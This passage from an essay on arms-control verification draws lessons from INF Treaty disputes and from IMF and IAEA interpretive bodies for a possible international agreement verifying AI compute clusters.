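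The rule did not help Russia with Aegis Ashore because it covered only canisters for ballistic missiles. The next subparagraph counted cruise missiles by their airframes, the bodies of the missiles, so a closed canister that might hold a Tomahawk did not count as a missile until someone showed that one was inside. If the drafters had written a similar presumption for cruise missile canisters at land-based launchers, the United States might have had to open its canisters in Romania or let Russia count them as missiles.

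An AI agreement could presume that every large cluster is available for training unless its owner proves otherwise. In the invented dispute, Country A would have had to show what its accelerators were doing before receiving the exemption. US export rules already contain a presumption about certain chips that come straight from a factory, but the US government decides whether an exporter has rebutted it.

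The words "to the satisfaction of the other Party" would be the weak point between rival governments, because they would let Country B reject any proof, and perhaps demand more in order to learn Country A's secrets. The agreement could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which tests were sufficient. It would also need to set a minimum size for the groups of chips it covered, since no government could prove that every small group complied.

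### A body that can rule

Unlike the Special Verification Commission, some international bodies can settle what an agreement means. According to Chayes and Chayes, the International Monetary Fund's governing body can interpret the fund's agreement, and used that power to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can find that a country has broken its inspection agreement. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* cites the board's findings against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, which meant that both countries had also violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a finding doesn't guarantee that the country will comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

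The United States and China would probably resist giving such a body power over their most valuable technology, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives each of them a veto. A more modest plan is an independent panel that rules only on what the text means and leaves the facts and any penalties to the governments. Such a panel could have decided what "objects" and "missile" meant in the INF Treaty, but Russia and the United States would both have had to accept that they might lose. If the panel had agreed with Russia about drones, the United States would have had to choose between its armed Predators and the treaty.
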